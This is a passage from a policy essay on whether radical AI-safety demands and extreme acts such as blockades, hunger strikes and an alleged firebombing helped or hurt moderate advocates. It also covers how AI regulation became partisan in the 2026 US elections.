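Defenders of radical demands can argue that such demands work by contrast rather than persuasion. In a 2017 article, *Centrist by Comparison*, the political scientist Gabor Simonovits found that people perceive a moderate position as closer to the center when they also see a more extreme one. A law that requires safety tests might therefore look like the sensible middle next to a treaty backed by airstrikes. Simonovits studied positions, whereas Simpson and colleagues mainly studied support for groups, so his article is better evidence for the popular version of the Overton window.

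A proposal can look more centrist without gaining support, though. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical agendas did not clearly increase support for moderates. A voter can agree that a testing law is the moderate option and still oppose it, or dismiss the entire debate as one for cranks.

Kestin and Soares tested persuasion directly at a talk Soares gave at Harvard on March 11, 2026, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended. The organizers gave them the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of them.

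The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it, and 54 stayed in the same range. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

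Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The result for newcomers is more useful, and it is encouraging for campaigners.

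But these newcomers were unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and on average they arrived with about the same estimates as the people who knew the subject well. The audience as a whole started at a median of 50%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the condition that companies go unimpeded, their median was 5%. People who think the danger is nonsense would mostly have stayed at home, and they are the ones a radical demand might drive away.

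Other features of the survey also bias it toward showing an increase. Some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the people who answered both would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. The study had no comparison group that heard a milder talk and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. One of the two researchers gave the talk.

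The survey's biggest limitation here is that nobody asked the audience whether they supported a worldwide ban, let alone one enforced by armies. It is decent evidence that a long, civil discussion of an extreme warning can make an interested audience more worried. But it falls far short of showing that the same warning makes voters or officials support an extreme policy, or even a moderate one.

### Signs that the radicals caused the shift

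If radical demands influenced governments, policies should include some of what the radicals proposed. The closest match is Biden's executive order, which required developers to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the government. The pause letter's signatories had asked for computing power to be tracked seven months earlier, and Yudkowsky had asked governments to track chips. But specialists had been writing about monitoring computing power for years, and the order did not include the ceiling on it that distinguished Yudkowsky's proposal from the others.

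The testing institutes are a looser match with the pause letter, whose signatories wanted audits and public funding for safety research. Amodei's call for the industry to coordinate its pace is also a looser match, since the letter was addressed to all laboratories. Biden's order, the summit agreements and the state laws contain no indefinite halt or military enforcement, so the borrowing that can be found is from the milder demand for a pause.

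Moderates should also have gained by comparison. Evidence of this would be a legislator defending a testing law by pointing out that it was not a pause, or an official agreeing to meet a moderate group to avoid dealing with a radical one. Memoirs, emails and interviews with legislative staff could show this but so far have not. A slogan like "this is not a ban" would be weak evidence, because politicians offer such reassurance whether or not anyone has proposed a ban.

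Timing is easier to check. A demand that mattered should come before the shift, and the shift should be larger where the demand got more attention. The 2023 demands came before the shift, but so did the release of GPT-4. The 2025 demands came too late to have influenced the state laws. They came long before the essay of September 2026, and Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in happened in between. A researcher could test the effect of attention by comparing legislators whose local news covered the book heavily with similar legislators whose local news did not.

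### The best case on each side

The best argument from defenders of radical demands is that officials tend to use whatever proposals already exist when they respond to a frightening event. For example, assume there is a 40% chance of a serious AI incident in the next two years, and that after an incident a legislature would pass a strong law 50% of the time if someone had worked it out in advance, and a comparable law 30% of the time otherwise. Preparing the law would then raise the chance of passing one by 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points, even though the proposal would look useless until the incident. On this view, the superintelligence statement mattered even though the Hugging Face break-in did more, because the statement and its predecessors had made slowing down a familiar idea that company heads could turn to in September.

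Defenders of radical demands can also argue that the harm critics predicted in 2023 didn't arrive, at least that year. Reporters laughed at Yudkowsky's article when it came out in March, but any damage it did to the cause's credibility didn't stop 28 countries from signing a declaration about catastrophic AI risks that November.

The critics' best argument is that governments did almost nothing that required a radical to suggest it. They tested models, shared information and held summits, all of which moderates had asked for. Voters were already worried, and company heads had been making alarming statements for a decade. The preparation argument also favors people who draft workable laws over someone who writes a magazine article about airstrikes. In the numbers above, a moderate who drafts the same law earns the same 8 points without causing headlines about nuclear war. The good results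 of 2023 do not show that the article was harmless, because things might have gone better without it.

The critics have the stronger case about Yudkowsky's proposal, and the defenders have a reasonable one about the pause letter. The letter probably added to the attention that led to the executive order and the summits, although GPT-4 would have drawn some of that attention by itself. There is no good evidence that the proposal for a treaty enforced by airstrikes had a large effect in either direction. The shifts of 2026 look mostly like responses to what AI systems did. Yudkowsky's two decades of argument may have shaped the people who now run the companies, but that would be evidence for the value of writing and arguing over a long period, and little evidence about the value of one extreme demand.

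### Judging the next demand

Anyone planning a new radical demand should first write down which official it is meant to influence and what that official would do without it. If a milder proposal is waiting for votes, the demand can make that proposal look moderate only if the same people hear about both. It also helps to check whether supporters would accept the demand's most quotable sentence as a headline. A demand prepared for the next incident needs enough detail for a legislator to use it within weeks.

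The most convincing sign that radical demands worked would be a clause in a bill or treaty that matches the radicals' text and that nobody else was proposing. Rising concern in polls is much weaker evidence, particularly if people give jobs or electricity bills as the reason. To measure a trend, pollsters would have to repeat a question word for word, ideally before and after a demand. A demand has probably backfired if legislators who had been considering a moderate bill begin to cite the radicals as a reason to drop it.

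## Whether extreme acts discredit AI safety advocates

The people behind the pause letter and the treaty proposal broke no laws. Since early 2025, other activists have blockaded AI companies' offices and gone on hunger strike outside them, and in April 2026 a man who feared human extinction allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home. Critics had predicted that such acts would discredit everyone who warns about AI. Whether they did depends partly on who was responsible. Some of these people had founded campaign groups, while the man accused of the firebombing had only posted on one group's forum.

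### Blockades and hunger strikes

Much of the civil disobedience comes from Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Farahn Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. They then founded Stop AI. Reichstadter had already protested for other causes, including a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022.

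On February 22, 2025, Stop AI members chained shut the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue necessity, a defense for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. A jury convicted her of four offenses, including trespassing and unlawful assembly, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). The verdict is weak evidence of how ordinary people see AI risk, because a juror who shared Kaufmyn's fears could still have found that she broke the law.

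The hunger strikes of September 2025 were lawful. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic and asked Dario Amodei to stop developing the most advanced AI. Michael Trazzi made a milder request to Google DeepMind. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Several technology publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

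A second round of protests began on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand limits on AI development. Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Stop AI members later blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* (2026). A few days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found him there on December 2, his tenth day without food.

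Callender made more specific requests than Reichstadter had. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, lobby for an AI treaty between two countries, and warn its users about its product. He also asked Californians to call their governor and request a legislative session on the subject. Officials can act on that last request even if Anthropic never replies.

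### The lockdown at OpenAI

In November 2025, Stop AI reported one of its founders, Kirchner, to the police. According to the group's statement, which appears in the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's funds, and had renounced nonviolence. The victim feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI said it had also kept him from the money and expelled him.

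OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on November 21. An employee told colleagues that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to a message first reported by Wired and quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. Someone also called 911 about a man making threats near one of the offices, but City Journal found it unclear whether the man was Kirchner. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). There is no report that he attacked anyone at OpenAI.

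The group also lost a chance to make its case. Kirchner, Kaufmyn and Reichstadter had invited reporters to a press conference with AI experts that morning about their upcoming trial for the blockade, but the news that day was about a missing man and a possible attack.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, traveled from Texas to San Francisco, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property before dawn on April 10, 2026, and set fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told guards he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. According to Villalobos, he was carrying a document that discussed extinction by AI and advocated killing.

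Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. State prosecutors brought eight charges, including two of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to all the state charges on May 5.

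His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was in acute psychosis. At a bail hearing in May, she told the judge that he had no criminal record, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and had more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The prosecutor replied that he had planned the trip for weeks. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody to protect the public. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins had said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges* (2026). By July 8, the court had heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which usually means treatment instead of prosecution. The defense was not seeking diversion then, according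 to ABC7 San Francisco, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, because they thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if a member of a campaign group turned out to have helped him, the attack would reflect far worse on that group than it does now.

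Two shootings should not count as acts by people worried about extinction. In the first, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a sign opposing data centers. This suggests a local dispute over construction. The second, a later shooting at Altman's home, has no known link to fears about AI.

### Who got the blame

In its first statement after the federal charges, OpenAI welcomed "a good faith debate" and did not blame its critics. A spokesperson said that democracy had no place for violence against anyone, whichever side of the debate they were on (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*). Later that week, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, went further, saying that some of the conversation about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026,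 *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). He described "doomers" as one extreme, with a dark view of humanity, and people who promise a life of leisure as the other.

Critics had made a similar argument about Kirchner. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes the press release for the November press conference, in which Kirchner compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to allowing the murder of everyone on Earth.

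Advocates reply that a true warning does not become false because someone acts violently on it. They are right, and one young man's behavior in San Francisco is no basis for judging the chance of an AI catastrophe. But Lehane's complaint was about consequences, and a true warning can still push a few people toward violence. If a message reaches 50 million people and moves one in 50 million of them to violence, the people who spread it should expect about one attack. Preventing a catastrophe may justify that risk, but advocates can still reduce it by choosing their words carefully.

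The wording of a warning about AI matters because some wordings contain an argument for force. Most people think it is permissible to use force to stop a murder, so someone who takes literally the idea that AI researchers are murderers needs only one more step to justify attacking them. "This technology could kill everyone, so governments should ban it" is just as alarming, but it calls for action by governments.

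Lehane's position also has problems. He works for a company that profits when people worry less about AI. His boss, Altman, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so a rule against spreading that fear would apply to Altman too. Trazzi made this point at a march in March 2026, when he told reporters that the heads of the laboratories say the risk is real. Angelo adds that AI executives have added to public hostility by predicting mass unemployment.

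We also don't know how much the warnings contributed to the attack. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he might have done something dangerous without ever hearing of AI risk, though the warnings could still have shaped his choice of target. Ward's account doesn't settle this, since according to the Associated Press (2026) she also says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI.

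### How far the damage went

Before either the lockdown or the firebombing, Anton Leicht predicted damage to moderates. Figures on donations, membership and meetings with officials, along with polls that name the safety groups, would test his prediction most directly. News coverage and public events give less direct evidence.

Reporters linked moderates to the attack. Within five days, Fortune had published an article about the questions facing PauseAI and Stop AI, though neither is known to have been involved. PauseAI had to explain that the suspect had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story. The Future of Life Institute condemned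 the violence in the same story.

That story contains nothing about what either group wants governments to do. Articles about the hunger strikes were more useful to the cause. Thubron explained what the strikers feared and asked for, and Tom's Hardware, though rather flippant about Callender, described the dispute over a treaty in some detail. These are only a few articles, but the difference fits Wasow's finding that violence by protesters shifts headlines from their cause to disorder.

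Details also became more alarming as they spread. City Journal reported that the Stop AI member had refused to let Kirchner buy a weapon with the group's money. In its own statement, as quoted in the forum post, the group mentioned a refusal to give him money and, separately, a fear that he might get a weapon. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian says he would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. The Associated Press story quotes him without that condition.

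Stop AI itself was probably hurt most. Fortune says the group's momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner disappeared, but its members were still blocking doors a year later.

There is less sign of damage to other advocates. Nearly 200 people joined a lawful march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, four months after the lockdown, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* (2026). Trazzi, who helped organize it, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Attendance fell to just over 100 at the November protest, but that was on a Thursday and the March one was on a weekend, so the fall doesn't show that the firebombing scared people away.

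Who attended the November protest is more informative. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, had professional reputations to lose, but they were still willing to stand with protesters outside an AI company seven months after the firebombing. Anthropic also acknowledged in its share prospectus that letting AI systems design their next generations without supervision would be unsafe. In September, Amodei and Altman both said the industry needed to pace itself.

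If the attack had made all concern about AI disreputable, former insiders and company heads would probably not have behaved this way. But advocates may still have lost some credibility. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the firebombing and the autumn, gave people a new reason to worry. Advocates might have gained even more from it without the firebombing.

Polls about AI in general are little help in judging whether extreme acts discredit safety advocates. The NBC News poll that Angelo cites, for example, came before the attack and was not about safety groups. Angelo also found social media comments that cheered the attacker. The people who post such comments are a tiny and unrepresentative group, but someone might read the comments as encouragement, which is a separate danger from discredit.

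### Whether moderates can keep their distance

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues against building a popular movement of any kind, even a lawful one. He says most voters who favor AI regulation care about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and few follow arguments about losing control of AI. A movement that wants their support would have to simplify its message and make uncomfortable alliances. Because the public knows so little about AI safety, he expects the movement's most visible and extreme moments to define the subject for most people.

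Opponents will then use those moments against policy experts who had no part in them. Leicht accepts the research finding that radicals help moderates, but says this happens only if people see the two as clearly distinct. He thinks AI safety groups will struggle with this because they often share funders. He also mentions MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety and has begun to send some of them into movement building. As a precedent he cites the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor to AI safety work who went to prison for fraud. Leicht says it hurt the field badly even though it got less coverage than visible protests usually do.

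His second worry is that public opposition could look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If the same few donors had visibly organized it, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it. He recommends that funders of AI safety work avoid movement building and instead support groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as the youth organization Encode.

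The incidents since then support part of this argument. Reporters connected moderate groups with extreme acts through a Discord account and the fact that Stop AI's founders had met through PauseAI, but no report traced the firebombing to a shared donor. Moderate groups are therefore linked to extreme acts even more easily than Leicht expected, which strengthens his warning. His remedy looks weaker, because cutting off funding to every protest group would not have prevented either story.

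Leicht also argues that mass movements can't change their demands as the technology changes. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for instance, would now be asking for something unworkable. The November protesters are some evidence against this, since they had moved on to recursive self-improvement, which became a pressing issue much more recently. But a hundred committed activists can change their demands more easily than a million supporters could.

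Supporters of a broad movement answer that expert advocacy has stalled against industry money and an unfriendly administration, and that politicians respond to voters regardless of who organized them. Coxon made a version of this argument in November, when he said slowing AI had become more a political problem than a technical one. A large movement could also reduce the discredit from extreme acts in a way Leicht doesn't consider. If PauseAI or a similar group were as familiar as Friends of the Earth, a blockade by Stop AI would be more likely to make that group look reasonable by comparison.

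Some supporters might add that a lawful movement gives frightened people something peaceful to do. The two cases here don't look encouraging, since Kirchner came to Stop AI through PauseAI and Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's forum. But they are a biased sample, because someone whom a local PauseAI group talked out of violence would never appear in a court record.

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. His 2025 post, *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, gives another reason to be a moderate, which is that moderates get better feedback on their ideas. A researcher who wants an AI company to adopt a safeguard has to persuade engineers who know the subject and will object to any mistake, while an activist can rouse the public with a simpler argument and hears fewer expert objections.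 Shlegeris concedes that working with companies can make a person too friendly to them.

Shlegeris's argument is mainly about judgment, but it also bears on reputation. If a moderate has persuaded an engineer with an experiment, a firebombing is unlikely to undo that, because the experiment's results still hold. A moderate whose influence depends on a legislator's general impression of AI safety is more likely to lose that influence after an attack. But companies can ignore good advice that costs too much, and a moderate with no public support has little leverage over them.

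### What distancing achieves

After the firebombing, every organization involved condemned violence. Almost any organization would have done the same, so a skeptical reader will learn little from it. PauseAI's rule against illegal activity is more convincing because it was in place before the attack and required a sacrifice. Reichstadter and Kirchner wanted civil resistance, and they pursued it in another group.

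But separation also removes a restraint on the people who leave or are expelled. The founders of Stop AI left a group that would have restrained them. When Stop AI in turn expelled Kirchner, its members lost whatever influence they still had over him, and within days nobody knew where he was. That doesn't mean they should have kept him. Warning the police was the step most likely to protect anyone, because expulsion alone only leaves a dangerous person unobserved.

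Distancing also fails if outsiders can't follow it. In April 2026, Stop AI announced that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Yet Gazetteer SF, covering Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, described Reichstadter as the best-known activist currently affiliated with the group. He had also joined the March protest, where members of PauseAI and other groups marched under the name Stop the AI Race. A newspaper reader who reads about PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race in the same month can't be expected to remember which of them forbids its members to block doors.

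Moderation is a limited way to find dangerous people on a forum because they are rare, and most of the people flagged can be harmless. Suppose one of a forum's 5,000 members is dangerous. A very good moderator might have a 90% chance of flagging that person and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. The moderator would flag about 51 people, at least 50 of them harmless. The one ambiguous message among the 34 in PauseAI's case would be hard to tell apart from ordinary anger. Clear rules against threats still help because they let a group act quickly on obvious cases and show afterward that it did.

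Advocates who distance themselves from everything radical risk blurring the difference between nonviolent protest and violence. A hunger striker harms nobody else, but a moderate group that denounces strikers in the same terms as arsonists makes them sound alike. A group that disagrees with a strike would do better to say so and reserve its condemnation for violence.

### Before and after the next act

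Anyone planning a protest should ask whether a stranger could take its language as permission to hurt a named person. They should also find out which current or former groups reporters could connect to the participants, and whether those groups have already published rules against violence. It also matters who can stop the protest from escalating. A blockade with trained organizers is safer in this respect than a call for supporters to do whatever they think is necessary.

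The best test of whether an attack discredits AI safety advocates would compare groups named in the news coverage with similar groups that weren't. Suppose that in the three months after an attack, the number of monthly donors falls by 10% at the named groups and rises by 5% at the others. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the coverage lowered donor growth at the named groups by about 15 percentage points. This comparison would miss any harm to the cause as a whole, because that would affect both sets of groups. A survey experiment could detect some of that harm by reminding a randomly chosen half of the participants about the attack before asking everyone about a testing law.

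The clearest sign that an extreme act has discredited advocates who had no part in it would be a change in how officials and allies treat them. For example, legislators who used to meet with moderate groups might begin to cancel and mention the attack, or respected researchers might stop signing statements because of who else has signed. A week of hostile headlines is a much weaker sign, since any act of violence would draw some, whether or not moderates lost support.

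## How AI safety can become a partisan issue

Even if an extreme act doesn't damage moderate advocates' reputations, they can still lose if AI safety becomes one party's cause. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law that every Democrat supports needs four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

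A law can become partisan even if its overall support doesn't change. Suppose 70% of voters in each of two equally large parties support an AI testing law, and a campaign then raises support to 90% in one party and lowers it to 50% in the other. Overall support is still 70%, but the second party's legislators have much less reason to vote for the law.

### How party cues work

Few voters have time to study AI policy, so many judge a proposal by which politicians favor it, a signal that political scientists call a party cue. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes party cues as often unreliable shortcuts that people use on issues scientists understand far better than the public does. Cues can also push people away from a policy. A Republican who hears a leading Democrat call for an AI treaty may turn against the treaty for that reason.

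Climate change shows how partisan an issue can become. In 2026, Gallup found that 68% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans expected global warming to threaten their way of life. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said human activity causes climate change. The share of Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change fell from an average of 15% between 2009 and 2016 to 6% in 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026).

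*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) investigated the source of the Republican shift by combining nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. It found that skepticism about climate science rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. An experiment with 3,000 Americans supported this. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, argues that Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change mostly from politicians with opposing commitments. If this is right, enthusiastic support from one party's politicians can harm a cause by turning the other party's voters against it.

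Party cues have limited power, though. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested 70 real news articles about political proposals, with and without their party cues, on 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, smaller than in earlier experiments with invented material. A party split probably takes years of repetition, and it also needs politicians to talk about the subject. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical about climate change, but that following the news made no difference to their views on evolution.

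Hunger strikers and magazine writers don't lead political parties, so their acts and demands can split voters by party only if one party's politicians adopt the demands or the other party's politicians use them to attack their opponents. Both have happened to some extent with AI, but extreme measures explain surprisingly little of this.

### SB 1047 and the "doomer" label

The first big legislative fight over AI safety did not follow party lines. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi, OpenAI and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it a few weeks after endorsing Trump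 for president.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that AI was already causing. But her objection applied to any warning about extinction, including the mild one-sentence statement that heads of AI companies signed in 2023. Governor Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Nothing suggests that SB 1047 would have become law without Yudkowsky's article.

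Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, provided the clearest example of an extreme demand being used against the AI safety cause. In June 2023, about two months after Yudkowsky's article, he published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared people who fear AI to a doomsday cult and cited calls for airstrikes on data centers as a sign of where their thinking led. He also argued that the greatest risk was China winning the race to dominate AI, and that large companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. The calls for airstrikes made his case more vivid, but he had commercial and geopolitical reasons to oppose regulation and would very likely have done so anyway.

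The label "doomer" has stuck to AI safety advocates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that industry-backed political committees apply it to the whole AI safety community, and accuse that community of holding back American progress and seeking rules that would favor Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Both attacks are about money as much as beliefs. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder who is also among the AI safety movement's largest funders and has given heavily to Democrats. A moderate group he funds is easier to tie to one party than Stop AI is, even though Stop AI uses more disruptive tactics, such as blocking doors.

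The firebombing of Sam Altman's home gave the label "doomer" a new use, as when OpenAI's Chris Lehane criticized doomers after the attack. The industry had already been fighting AI safety laws for two years, so the attack was at most a pretext for its opposition.

### The Trump administration and state laws

The administration's hostility also began before the hunger strikes and blockades of 2025. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The order did not impose a pause on AI development.

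The White House has also opposed a moderate AI safety proposal from a Republican. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative and former Google employee, wrote a transparency bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee unanimously but died in the Senate. Fiefia had not asked for a moratorium, so neither extreme demands nor ties to Democratic donors seem to explain the opposition. Republican voters don't appear to have held the bill against him, since in June 2026 he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

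The administration's larger aim has been to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. Four attempts stand out:

- A proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
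- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the three later attempts to override state AI laws is a statute. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI went to court over Colorado's law, which was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and had nothing to do with extinction.

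The tech industry has publicly given economic reasons for opposing state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimated that federal preemption would save the government $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, and the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Trump's main stated reason for not slowing AI down is that China would gain an advantage. Companies and officials with these motives would oppose state laws even if nobody had called for a ban on AI development.

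The FRONTIER Act is the closest Congress has come to a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. A draft they circulated in June would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the election, Trahan rewrote the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. This is the most worrying sign of a party split in the record, and it came from an election that strengthened Democrats, not from a protest.

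### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules, while Public First wanted stricter ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million raised by one Public First group came from Anthropic.

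NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%). Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won (59%). These percentages overstate Leading the Future's influence because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Public First helped elect Wiener to Congress, along with Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law.

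The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. The RAISE Act is a disclosure law, so the industry's biggest attack of the year was on a moderate. If radicals had caused the hostility, one would expect the money to be spent against politicians who wanted a ban.

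Both committees backed candidates from each party, but their donors' other spending favored Republicans. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Democrats then ran against the industry and won. The party split is therefore forming partly around the companies themselves. Voters may come to see AI companies as Republican, which would make regulating them look Democratic.

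### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord, which is not enforceable in court, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Trump had earlier called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

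Extreme measures probably played little part in this change of tone. The accord came five weeks before an election, after the Hugging Face break-in, public calls for a slower pace from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and months of polls showing that voters distrusted AI. It contains nothing that the radicals wanted. If the administration backed self-policing to head off something stronger, the threat was an ordinary law from a Democratic Congress.

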